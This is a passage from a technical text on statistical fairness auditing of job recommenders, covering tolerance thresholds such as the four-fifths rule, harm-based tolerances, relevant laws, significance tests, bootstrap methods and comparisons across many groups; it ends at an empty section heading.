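The rule has spread into fairness software, often without its exceptions. One example is a free audit toolkit that Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Aequitas*. The software divides each group's result by that of a reference group and treats the ratio as fair if

τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1/τ

The user can set τ to any value up to 1. The paper's example is 0.8, the "80% rule", which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.25. A sample report in the Aequitas documentation, run with no threshold specified, also uses 0.8.

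The user also chooses the reference group. The default is the largest group. The alternatives, listed in the University of Chicago's *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit*, are the group with the lowest value on the metric and a group that the user names. With the precisions from the running example, each option gives a different verdict:

| Reference group | Ratios of the other groups to it | Flagged |
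|---|---|---|
| A, the largest | B 0.93, C 0.87, D 0.78 | D |
| D, the lowest precision | A 1.28, B 1.19, C 1.11 | A |
| B, named by the auditor | A 1.07, C 0.94, D 0.84 | none |

The lowest value is a sensible reference for error rates, because the group with the lowest error rate is the best served. For precision, the group with the lowest value is the worst served, so the software flags A for its high precision and can't flag D, which is the reference.

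The choice between counting hits and counting misses matters even more. The toolkit can compare precision, but the sample report compares false discovery rates. A group's false discovery rate is the share of its recommendations that were misses, or 1 minus its precision. For A and D these rates are 0.700 and 0.765, and their ratio is 1.09, well inside the band. With A as the reference, the software would flag a group only if its precision fell below 0.125. If the reference group's precision is 0.2 or less, a group with no hits passes, because its false discovery rate of 1 is at most 1.25 times the reference's. An absolute tolerance doesn't have this problem, because two groups' precisions differ by the same amount as their false discovery rates.

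Watkins and Chen surveyed other toolkits as of February 2022. The thresholds they found in the documentation were mostly the same number in different forms.

| Toolkit | Documented threshold |
|---|---|
| Aequitas | 0.8 to 1.25, for several measures |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | ratio less than 0.2 short of equality, whichever group is on top |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | lowest group's rate above 0.8 of the highest group's |
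| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | bands: below 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9, above 0.9 |
| H2O.ai | 0.8 to 1.25, with a caution about using 0.8 for other measures |
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | none |

Watkins and Chen praise Fairlearn for not suggesting a threshold. But they also found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn and used the 0.8 threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead.

### Does 0.8 mean anything for precision?

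The four-fifths rule has no authority as a tolerance for precision because it concerns selection rates, and equalizing either measure across groups can make the other unequal. In the earlier example of 100 candidates from each of two groups, equal precision left selection rates of 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4. Equal selection rates left precisions of 0.80 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.45. A site that applied the four-fifths threshold to precision could therefore pass with selection rates that fail the rule itself.

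The rule also assumes that a low number is bad for the group that has it, as a low selection rate is for applicants. Low precision is bad for people receiving recommendations, but when the groups consist of people being recommended, the site can be mistreating the group with the higher marginal precision.

Even an arbitrary convention can be a reasonable choice of tolerance, because the company under audit didn't pick it. When companies set their own tolerances, they have an incentive to choose ones they already meet, and nobody can compare their results.

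This reply justifies fixing a number, but not 0.8 in particular. A company can also still influence the result under a convention, because it picks the reference group, the definition of a hit and whether to count hits or misses. Watkins and Chen also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. A team that has to reach 0.8 can tune its system to 0.81 and stop, however the remaining difference affects users. The convention would be more useful if a regulator fixed all the measurement choices as well. Otherwise, a company does better to derive a tolerance from its own product and publish the reasoning.

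### Working back from harm

One way to derive the tolerance is to start with how much a gap harms the people it disadvantages. The calculation for groups A and D in the running example follows.

1. A gap of 0.065 over ten vacancies is 0.65 fewer useful vacancies per user per list.
2. Suppose a job search lasts 12 weeks and the site sends one list a week. A member of D then sees 12 × 0.65, or 7.8, fewer useful vacancies than a member of A (28.2 against 36).
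3. Suppose people apply to one in four of the useful vacancies they see, and one application in ten leads to an interview. It then takes 40 useful vacancies to produce one interview, and missing 7.8 of them costs 0.195 interviews. That is about one lost interview for every five members of D.
4. Decide what loss would be acceptable. Say it is one interview for every ten members, or 0.1 per search.
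5. Convert that loss back into precision:

tolerance = acceptable loss × useful vacancies per interview ÷ vacancies shown per search

The tolerance here is 0.1 × 40 ÷ 120, or 0.033, at which the auditor flags pairs A–C and B–D as well as A–D. By the same formula, the original tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a loss of 0.15 interviews per search, or three for every 20 members.

Only step 4 is a value judgement. The site can measure the quantities in steps 2 and 3, and it should use the same rate of interviews per useful vacancy for every group. Suppose D's members need 60 useful vacancies to get an interview because recruiters treat them badly. If the site used D's own rate, the recruiters' bias would raise the tolerance to 0.05.

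The calculation also shows why a tolerance set for one kind of hit can't be used for another. In the French experiment, about 0.04% of recommended vacancies led to a hire. If another group's rate were 0.03%, the absolute gap would be only 0.0001, but over 120 vacancies that would mean 12 fewer jobs per 1,000 people. Each hire matters so much more that the tolerance has to be hundreds of times smaller.

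Multiplying by the number of users changes the picture again. The table compares each group with A over a 12-week search.

| Group | Gap from A | Useful vacancies lost per member | Members | Lost by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.020 | 2.4 | 6,000 | 14,400 |
| C | 0.038 | 4.56 | 900 | 4,104 |
| D | 0.065 | 7.8 | 120 | 936 |

B has the smallest gap, but its total loss is 15 times D's. A tolerance on the total, such as 1,000 vacancies, would flag B and C but not D, whose members each lose the most. Totals make a poor fairness rule because a small enough group could never exceed the limit, but they are useful for deciding which problem to fix first.

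This arithmetic treats every lost vacancy as equally valuable, though the first useful vacancy on a list probably matters more than the fifth. It also assumes that the site could have supplied the missing vacancies, but the site can't do that where suitable jobs are scarce.

### Noticeable differences, retraining and the cost of a flag

For films or music, a hit has no consequence as measurable as an interview, so an auditor could set the tolerance at the smallest difference in precision that users notice. To find it, the site would replace more and more of the good items on randomly chosen users' lists with weaker ones and record when satisfaction ratings or return visits began to fall.

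This method works poorly for job recommendations. On a list of ten vacancies, each with a 30% chance of being useful, the number of useful ones typically varies by about 1.45 either way by chance, so nobody would notice 0.65 fewer. Over 12 lists, the shortfall of 7.8 is larger than the typical variation of about 5. Even then, members of D never see the lists that members of A get, and may conclude that there aren't many jobs around. They can lose an interview without noticing the vacancy that would have led to it.

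Variation between retrained models limits how small the tolerance can be in practice. Engineers retrain recommenders regularly, and random steps in training can give different results even on identical data. If ten retrained versions of the example system had A–D gaps ranging from 0.04 to 0.09, the pair could be flagged at a tolerance of 0.05 one week and not the next, even though no one had improved the system. The auditor can avoid this by averaging the gap over several versions. Widening the tolerance to cover the whole range would be a mistake, because it would allow larger gaps in less stable systems.

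If two versions have the same overall precision but different gaps between groups, the operator can use the one with the smaller gap. Watkins and Chen note that in lending, regulators may ask for evidence that a model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) gives a related reason for not reusing a threshold across data sets. Its audit pairs similar people and measures how often the person in the more protected context gets the worse outcome. Chance produces some of these worse outcomes even in a fair system, and how many depends on the data, so the audit compares the measured rate with the rate a fair system would produce on the same data, rather than with zero. Precision audits have the same problem, since noise makes the largest gap among several groups positive even when the system serves them all equally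 well.

The cost of errors also bears on the choice. Tang and colleagues distinguish formal certification, where falsely declaring a violation can bring heavy regulatory or organisational costs, from early screening, where missing a real disparity may cost more than an extra warning. It is tempting to turn this into a formula by setting the tolerance at the point where the expected benefit of an investigation equals its cost. Suppose an investigation costs $15,000 and closes the gap half the time, and that the company values each useful vacancy at $5. Over one 12-week search, the break-even gap is

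15,000 ÷ (0.5 × 5 × 120 × members) = 50 ÷ members

The tolerance is 0.008 for B, 0.056 for C and 0.417 for D. Even if D got no useful vacancies, it would fall short of A by only 0.300, so the company would never investigate. The formula has the same flaw as the tolerance on totals, and it makes protection depend on how many people share a characteristic.

A company can take costs into account more fairly by setting the same two tolerances for every group. A gap above the lower one, say 0.033, would prompt cheap checks of the data and labels, and a gap above the higher one, say 0.05, would prompt a full investigation. Fairplay's bands similarly include a middle range between a clear pass and a clear problem.

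### Who decides, and when

Engineers usually run the audit, but they are badly placed to decide what gap is acceptable. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that AI practitioners can't be expected to know everything relevant about how people use a product, and so shouldn't have to make consequential trade-offs about fairness. Converting the tolerance into interviews or jobs lets other people help choose it. A lawyer, a product manager or a group of job seekers can't say much about a precision gap of 0.033, but they can discuss whether one lost interview for every ten people is too many. The company still benefits from a lenient tolerance, which is a reason to involve people outside it and to publish the tolerance.

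Whoever chooses the tolerance has to do so before anyone computes the gaps, and has to fix the other design choices at the same time. In the running example, an auditor who wanted D to pass could leave the tolerance at 0.05 and compare D with B or with the mean of the four group precisions, or count misses instead of hits under a 0.8 rule. Each of these choices is defensible. In the protocol of *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, the auditor therefore fixes every design choice, including the criterion, both margins and the significance level, before examining the data.

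If a company has audited the same system before, it can ask someone who hasn't seen the earlier results to set the tolerance, or use a published method that bases it on harm. If experience shows that a tolerance was wrong, the company should apply a new one from the next audit onwards and report the old verdict unchanged.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that employers use to screen applicants. For each sex and race category, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets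 no pass mark. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 can comply, though publishing that figure may invite a discrimination claim under other laws.

The law doesn't require auditors to measure precision. It covers people who have applied for a particular position, so it doesn't apply to a site that sends vacancies to job seekers or suggests people who haven't applied. An auditor may also leave any category with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, as long as the published summary explains why. Group D, with 0.7% of users, would fall below that limit.

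The European Union's AI Act classes systems for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, which probably covers many job recommenders. Providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. They must also test each system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its purpose, but the Act lets them choose the threshold values. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

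The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as LinkedIn, to assess every year whether their services, including their recommenders, endanger fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable difference between groups, and voluntary standards don't either. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

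## Testing whether a gap exceeds the tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.05, the simple rule flags groups A and D in the running example because their precisions differ by 0.065. That gap describes only the users in the records. Records from another month would include other members of D and other vacancies, and the gap would be larger or smaller even if the system had not changed. To draw conclusions about the system, an auditor has to know how much chance could have changed the gap.

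### Standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For a group's per-user precision, it is the standard deviation of the users' precisions divided by the square root of the number of users:

SE(group) = SD / √n

Every group in the example has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error is 0.0025 for A's 10,000 users and 0.0228 for D's 120. The groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and combine as

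SE(gap) = √(SE(G)² + SE(H)²)

For A and D this gives 0.0230. Nearly all of it comes from D, so adding more users from A would hardly help.

The estimated gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors gives a 90% interval. The true gap lies above such an interval in about 5% of audits and below it in about 5%.

| Pair | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.020 | 0.0041 | 0.013 to 0.027 |
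| A–C | 0.038 | 0.0087 | 0.024 to 0.052 |
| A–D | 0.065 | 0.0230 | 0.027 to 0.103 |
| B–C | 0.018 | 0.0089 | 0.003 to 0.033 |
| B–D | 0.045 | 0.0230 | 0.007 to 0.083 |
| C–D | 0.027 | 0.0243 | −0.013 to 0.067 |

### Non-zero, too large or safely small

An auditor may want to show that a gap is not zero, that it is above the tolerance, or that it is below the tolerance. Each claim needs its own test, in which the auditor first assumes the opposite. The p-value is the probability, if that assumption were true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. By convention, the auditor rejects the assumption when p is below 0.05.

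| Pair | p, assuming the gap is zero | p, assuming it is at most 0.05 | p, assuming it is at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | < 0.001 | > 0.99 | < 0.001 |
| A–C | < 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A–D | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| B–C | 0.044 | > 0.99 | < 0.001 |
| B–D | 0.051 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| C–D | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The A–B gap is nearly five standard errors above zero and more than seven below the tolerance, so it is almost certainly both real and acceptable. An auditor who flagged every gap significantly different from zero would flag this one, although it amounts to a fifth of a vacancy per list.

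A–C passes the simple rule, but if its true gap were 0.05, about 8% of audits would produce a gap of 0.038 or less, so the auditor can't quite rule out a violation. The simple rule flags A–D, but if its true gap were exactly 0.05, 26% of audits would produce a gap of 0.065 or more by chance. The records are enough to show that A–B and B–C are within the tolerance, but not to prove that any pair violates it. The other four pairs are undecided.

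*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* uses three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise gets "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. The passing condition is an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators adopted to show that two versions of a medicine behave alike.

The choice of test determines whether a shortage of data helps or hurts the company. If an auditor acts only on proven violations, a company with 120 users in a group faces little risk of action and may gain by keeping fewer records. If the company must instead prove that the gap is small, it gains by collecting more data, which is why the pricing paper puts the burden of proof on the company. But the company may be unable to meet that burden even when there is no gap. If D's true precision equalled A's,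 the interval would fit between −0.05 and 0.05 in only about 41% of audits.

Some fairness certificates rest on much weaker evidence. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) issues one whenever the test fails to reject a gap of zero. Groups C and D would qualify, with a p-value of 0.27, although the gap between them could plausibly be 0.067. A certificate is also easier to get under this rule when the auditor examines fewer users.

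### How many users are enough

The A–D gap of 0.065 would count as a violation at the 5% level only if it exceeded the tolerance by at least 1.645 standard errors. It exceeds the tolerance by 0.015, so the standard error would have to be at most 0.015 / 1.645, or 0.0091, which would require roughly 810 users in D instead of 120.

Even 810 users would be too few to plan an audit around, because if the true gap is 0.065, half of all audits of that size will observe a smaller gap and miss the violation. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor has to replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, and D needs about 2,070 users. With only 120 users in D, the true gap would have to be about 0.107 for the same chance of detection, which would make D's precision 0.193, less than two thirds of A's.

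Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how extreme the outcomes must be before a test can reject equal treatment. The same reasoning applies to precision. Suppose recruiters invite 30% of the candidates a site shows them, the tolerance is 0.05, and the site has shown ten candidates from some group. If the group's true precision were 0.25, the lowest the tolerance allows, recruiters would still invite none of the ten 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of the time. With 11 candidates the figure drops to 4.2%, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 11 candidates to detect a violation.

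The sample size that matters for this test is the number of cases in the measure's denominator. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for clinical risk models, simulated a true gap of 0.05 in a measure that depends partly on patients who had the condition. The test detected the gap 15% of the time with 1,000 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. Many of those patients did not have the condition, so they added nothing to the part of the measure that depends on sick patients. Likewise, in an audit of candidates on recruiters' lists, candidates whom the site never showed add no information about precision.

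Gaps near the tolerance take a lot of data to test, even with a procedure designed to save data. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) let an auditor query a model about one person at a time and stop once there was enough evidence to decide whether the gap exceeded the tolerance. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the tolerance on the gap between men and women was 0.05. When the gap in positive predictions was 0.17, the auditor needed about 200 queries. When it was 0.09, the auditor needed about 2,400 on average, and over a quarter of runs reached no verdict within 4,000. When the gap in positive predictions among people who did earn more than $50,000 was 0.075 or 0.082, 80% and 70% of runs, respectively, ended without a verdict.

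The stopping rule in that study is approximate, and in one setting it wrongly rejected a model with a gap under 0.01 in two of 20 runs. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary p-value every day and stops when it first drops below 0.05 will get a false positive far more than 5% of the time, because each daily test adds another chance of one.

An undecided pair needs more data or another kind of evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests collecting more records, pooling small groups, or looking at how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses. The paper also recommends treating such a group as unresolved and publishing its size, its interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. For D, the most useful of these figures is the smallest detectable gap, 0.107, because it shows how large a gap the audit could easily have missed.

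### Certifying a violation

Tang and colleagues, whose definition of a tolerance the audit procedure follows, worked out a test for formal declarations. Let ε be the true gap in the direction that counts as harmful, and ε₀ the tolerance. The auditor tests

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀

The paper also gives a mirror-image version for shortfalls, which is the one an auditor needs when low precision is the harm.

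The test uses a method called empirical likelihood. The auditor gives every user in the group a weight, with all weights adding up to 1. Equal weights reproduce the observed gap and make the product of the weights as large as possible. To make the weighted gap equal 0.05 instead, the auditor of A and D has to shift weight towards the members of D with high precision, which lowers the product. The further the observed gap is from 0.05, the more it drops. When the observed gap is above the tolerance, the test statistic is

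T = −2 log (largest product that gives a gap of ε₀ ÷ product of equal weights)

When the observed gap is at or below the tolerance, T is 0.

The auditor sets the critical value by assuming that the true gap equals the tolerance, ε₀, because this is the acceptable gap most easily mistaken for a violation. Under this assumption, the observed gap falls below ε₀ about half the time, and T is then 0. The rest of the time, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution exceeds 2.71 10% of the time, so using 2.71 as the critical value keeps false declarations at 5% overall. If the true gap is smaller than ε₀, the chance of a false declaration shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

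With many users, T is close to the square of (gap − ε₀) / SE, and the cutoff of 2.71 is the square of 1.645, so the method gives the same answers as the ordinary test. For the pair A–D, T is about 0.43 and p is 0.26.

The auditor can also reverse the test to find the smallest gap that the data don't reject. Tang and colleagues read this lower bound in three ways:

- A bound above the tolerance certifies a violation. No pair in the example has one.
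- A bound above zero but no higher than the tolerance supports a real gap, without showing that it is too large. The bound for A–D is about 0.027.
- A bound of zero means that the data don't establish any gap in the harmful direction. C–D is the only such pair. Checking for a gap in the other direction takes a separate test.

The lower bounds for A–B (0.013) and A–D (0.027) give both pairs the middle reading, although the A–B gap is safely within the tolerance and the A–D gap may be twice the tolerance. An auditor who reports the lower bound should therefore also report the upper bound.

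In simulations with a tolerance of 0.25, the new test beat the standard one-sided t test when the data were skewed and the samples small. It is unclear how well the test would handle recommender data, where most users may have no hits and a few have several. In the skewed simulation, the long tail pointed in the direction of the violation. Rare hits give precision a long upper tail, but the harm is a shortfall, and the paper's simulations of shortfalls used only symmetric data.

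### Screening and its price

For early warnings, Tang and colleagues offer two tests that are more sensitive. The auditor splits the group's records into two halves and pairs each record in one half with a record in the other. The difference within a pair averages zero whatever the gap is, so it reflects only random variation. The sum within a pair averages twice the gap. The screening statistic starts with the evidence from the differences and adds the evidence from the sums only if the sums exceed twice the tolerance by a set margin. In the stronger version, the added evidence measures how far the gap is from zero rather than from the tolerance.

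The screening tests raise more false alerts than certification does. With the paper's settings, its formulas imply that the first screening test flags a group exactly at the tolerance about 9% of the time and the stronger one about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for certification. The small-sample results were much worse. The next table comes from a simulation with 26 groups of about 38 records each, using normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 and a standard correction for testing many groups at once.

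| True gap in every group | Result | Certification | t test | Screening | Stronger screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | audits with a false flag | 0% | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.25 (the tolerance) | audits with a false flag | 5% | 3% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.50 | violations found | 29% | 25% | 32% | 59% |

The certification test kept false declarations within its stated limit, but it missed 71% of groups whose gap was twice the tolerance. The stronger screening test found twice as many of these groups. But when every group's gap was just within the tolerance, it raised at least one false flag in nine out of ten audits.

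The screening tests also raise an alert about 5% of the time for a group with no gap, however much data the auditor collects, because the differences within pairs carry no information about the gap. An ordinary one-sided test with a looser threshold doesn't have this problem. If the auditor raises an alert whenever p is below 0.126, this test raises false alerts at the tolerance as often as the stronger screening test does in theory, and the rate falls to zero for smaller gaps. By the paper's large-sample formula, the stronger screening test catches 74% of violations two standard errors beyond the tolerance. The looser one-sided test catches 80%.

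The simple rule from the start of the audit is also a very loose screening test. If the true gap equals the tolerance, the rule flags it half the time, whatever the sample size. That may be acceptable when a flag leads only to a quick check of the data, but it is far too loose to justify a public accusation.

### When the reference is uncertain

Tang and colleagues applied their tests to COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending, using the predictive-parity comparison that its maker had relied on. Among defendants who scored 5 or more out of 10, they compared how often Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. The certification test showed with 90% confidence that the rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This result certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

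The paper compares its 2.51 with the lower bound of 1.87 points in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) and calls the larger figure a stronger certificate. But the test assumes that the error in the reference, here the rate among white defendants, is much smaller than ordinary sampling error. The counts that ProPublica published from the same data suggest that it isn't. Of 2,174 Black defendants with high scores, 1,369 (63.0%) reoffended, compared with 505 of 854 white defendants with high scores (59.1%). The reference comes from the smaller group, so it is the less certain of the two rates.

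An ordinary calculation from these counts, treating the white rate as exact, gives a lower bound of 2.51 points, the same as the paper's. Allowing for error in both rates lowers the bound to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. The 95% bound is below the 1-point tolerance, so the gap no longer counts as a violation at that level.

The problem is worst when an auditor compares two small groups. Suppose the job site has another group of 120 users, and the true gap between it and D is exactly 0.05. A test that treats one group's precision as exact uses a standard error of 0.0228 instead of the correct 0.0323, so it falsely declares a violation about 12% of the time rather than the intended 5%. Treating A's precision as exact does little harm when comparing A with D, because A has 10,000 users and its measured precision is almost exact compared with D's.

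Cherian and Candès avoid the assumption by using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing records. Their procedure recalculates both the reference and the group's result for each sample, so the final bound accounts for errors in both. This also works when the reference includes the group under test, as the overall average does.

### Repeated records from the same user

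All the standard errors so far are calculated over users. Recommendations to the same user are not independent, since ten vacancies shown to the same nurse in the same small town tend to succeed or fail together. Audit trails usually store one row per recommendation, and treating D's 1,200 rows as independent would give its precision a standard error of 0.0122 instead of 0.0228. Given the variation between users in the example, those 1,200 recommendations carry only about as much information as 345 independent ones.

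Mistakenly counting recommendations can change the test's conclusion. For A–C, it lowers the p-value from 0.08 to 0.007 for the null hypothesis that the gap is at least 0.05, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the gap is within the tolerance.

Heavy users can also distort the estimate itself. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each, in which members of group 1 had slightly worse outcomes than members of group 2 with the same score. They then added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 records and unusually good outcomes. These ten people supplied a sixth of the group's records. When the researchers treated all records as independent, group 1 appeared to have better outcomes than group 2 at most scores.

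Their correction gives each person the same total weight, however many records they have, and calculates uncertainty from the number of people. With this correction, the original pattern returned. The per-user average uses the same weighting, so it already prevents heavy users from getting extra weight in a precision audit.

The paper's argument for this choice uses a medical example. Wealthier patients may take a screening test repeatedly and so add many negative results, which lowers the apparent disease rate in groups with more wealthy members. A score of 0.6 should mean that 60% of people with that score have the disease, not that 60% of test records with that score are positive.

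For the standard error, an auditor with one precision figure per user can use the formula at the start of this section. For anything more complicated, the auditor can use the bootstrap, as long as it resamples users and not impressions (individual showings of an item):

1. From each group, draw as many users as the group has, at random and with replacement, so that some users appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all of a user's recommendations together.
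2. Calculate each group's per-user precision and the gap, keeping its sign.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gaps as the ends of a 90% interval.

For A–D, this gives an interval of about 0.027 to 0.103. Resampling individual recommendations would give about 0.045 to 0.085, which is much too narrow.

The right unit to resample depends on how the audit produced its records. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) tested which brands a language model recommends by running the same 50 prompts many times. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the audit resampled whole prompts, which made the intervals noticeably wider. In an audit of candidates shown to recruiters, records cluster by both candidate and recruiter, since one candidate appears on many lists and one recruiter judges many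 candidates. An auditor can resample candidates in one run and recruiters in another, then report the wider interval. That interval is only a rough guide, because the combined uncertainty from both kinds of clustering can be larger.

The bootstrap works for almost any summary, including medians and differences between systems, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out in their paper on distributions. But in simulations by Tang and colleagues for their earlier paper, bootstrap regions meant to contain the true disparities 95% of the time did so only about 90% of the time with two groups, while empirical likelihood came close to 95%. The shortfall didn't shrink as the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 records. Using a one-sided bound on both sides would produce this pattern, so the shortfall may not reflect a fault in the bootstrap. The bootstrap was also slower, taking 35 minutes instead of one for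 2,000 simulated audits of 4,000 records, but that is only about a second per audit.

Dependence can also make an ordinary test too cautious. When a developer runs two versions of a recommender on the same users, much of the random variation affects both versions and cancels out of the comparison. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* reports the same problem in testing whether a coefficient changed between two models fitted to the same insurance prices. The usual formula, which treats the two estimates as independent, flagged none of 34 insurers, while a formula that accounts for the shared data flagged 16. An auditor comparing two recommenders on the same users should therefore calculate each user's change in precision, then resample those changes.

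## Comparing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly shows a gap between two equally served groups in one audit out of 20, and false alarms become more likely as an audit compares more groups. With four equally served groups of the same size, at least one of the six pairs would show a significant gap in about 20% of audits. In their study of COMPAS, the reoffending score, Cherian and Candès audited 58 groups, which form 1,653 pairs. If all 58 were equally served, testing every pair at the 5% level would have produced about 83 false alarms on average.

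### Every pair, one reference or the average

| Design | Comparisons, 4 groups | Comparisons, 58 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 | 1,653 |
| One reference group | 3 | 57 |
| Overall average | 4 | 58 |

Only the all-pairs design tests every gap, including those between two small groups, but it also needs the strictest correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Suppose the 58 groups have 120 users each, with the same spread between users as in the running example. An auditor comparing every pair could declare a gap real only if it reached about 0.135. If the auditor instead compared each group with one large, precisely measured reference group, a gap of 0.076 would be enough.

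An all-pairs audit should record the direction of each gap as well as its size. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define a model's unfairness as the largest signed gap over all ordered pairs of groups. Every pair appears in both orders, so the result equals the largest absolute gap, but the auditor also learns which group is ahead. Ajarra and Basu apply the definition to rates of positive predictions. Direction matters at least as much for precision, because when the groups are the ones being recommended, the group with lower precision may not be the one worse off.

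Comparing every group with a single reference group can miss gaps between the other groups. If the auditor in the running example picks C as the reference, the gaps are 0.038 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.027 for D, all within the 0.05 tolerance, but A and D are 0.065 apart. Two groups on opposite sides of the reference can each be within the tolerance and still differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 prevents this, but it can also flag groups that belong to no pair with a gap above 0.05.

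A poor reference can also hide a shortfall that several groups share. Suppose the site has two more small groups, E and F, with precisions of 0.240 and 0.230, and the auditor compares each disadvantaged group with D. E and F are both within 0.005 of D and pass easily, though they are at least 0.06 behind A. Using the overall average as the reference has the same weakness when most users belong to badly served groups. Comparing groups cannot detect a system that serves all of them badly, which is a reason to add a minimum standard.

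### Tolerance is not transitive

An auditor can't sort groups into classes of "equally served" groups by joining up the pairs that pass. In the running example, A and C are within the tolerance of each other, and so are C and D, so joining these pairs would put A and D in the same class even though they are not within the tolerance of each other. If ten groups had precisions spaced 0.02 apart, all nine neighbouring pairs would pass, but the groups at the two ends would differ by 0.18.

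Passing results can't be combined across audits either. If one team clears A against C and another clears C against D, the two results together don't clear A against D. Similarly, each new version of a recommender can be within 0.05 of the one before while the tenth is far from the first.

For a pass-or-fail result, however, the auditor needs only the precision gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, because if any pair exceeds the tolerance, that pair does. This largest gap is misleading when the data are noisy.

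### Why the largest gap is too large

Suppose a site has ten groups of 120 users, and the recommender's true precision is the same for every group. Each group's measured precision has a standard error of 0.0228, so some groups come out too high and others too low by chance. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured precision is 3.08 standard errors, or 0.070. With a tolerance of 0.05, the simple rule would falsely flag at least one of the 45 pairs in about 87% of audits.

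Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined. These included the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups, the largest and the mean distance from the average, the variance across groups, and an index from research on economic inequality. Several of these are standard outputs of fairness software. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, the bias grew with the number of groups.

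The bias can therefore make one characteristic look more problematic than another just because it has more categories. For 1,200 equally served users, the expected largest gap is 0.011 if they are split into two groups and 0.070 if they are split into ten. An auditor who ranked characteristics by largest gap would tend to put a ten-band age variable above sex even if the recommender served every group equally well.

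The researchers have no formula for correcting the largest gap, so they switch to the variance, for which the bias has an exact size:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the last term and replaces any negative result with zero. In the running example, the four precisions have a variance of 0.00076, and their average squared standard error is 0.00015, nearly all of it from group D. The corrected variance is 0.00061, so the standard deviation between groups falls from 0.028 to 0.025.

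This corrects the estimate but not its margin of error. The usual source for that is the bootstrap, but each resample adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. The fix is to subtract the noise twice (almost exactly) in each resample. Lum and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals contained the true variance when 5,000 people were divided into 100 groups:

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
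|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The difference also showed up on real data. The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared groups by race and by age on the share of high earners it identified. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggests a clear disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

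The corrected variance doesn't replace the largest gap, because it doesn't identify the worst-served group and few people could say what variance is acceptable. It may also be tiny when one group in 100 is served terribly and the rest equally well. An auditor can still use the largest gap by comparing it with the gaps that chance produces. *KAISEN*, the auditing method for clinical risk models, does this by shuffling the group labels 5,000 times and recalculating the largest gap in error rates each time. The shuffled data contain the same small groups, so their largest gaps have the same upward bias. For the ten groups of 120 users, the largest gap would have to exceed about 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level. A significant result shows that some gap exists, but not that any gap exceeds the tolerance.

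### Controlling false flags

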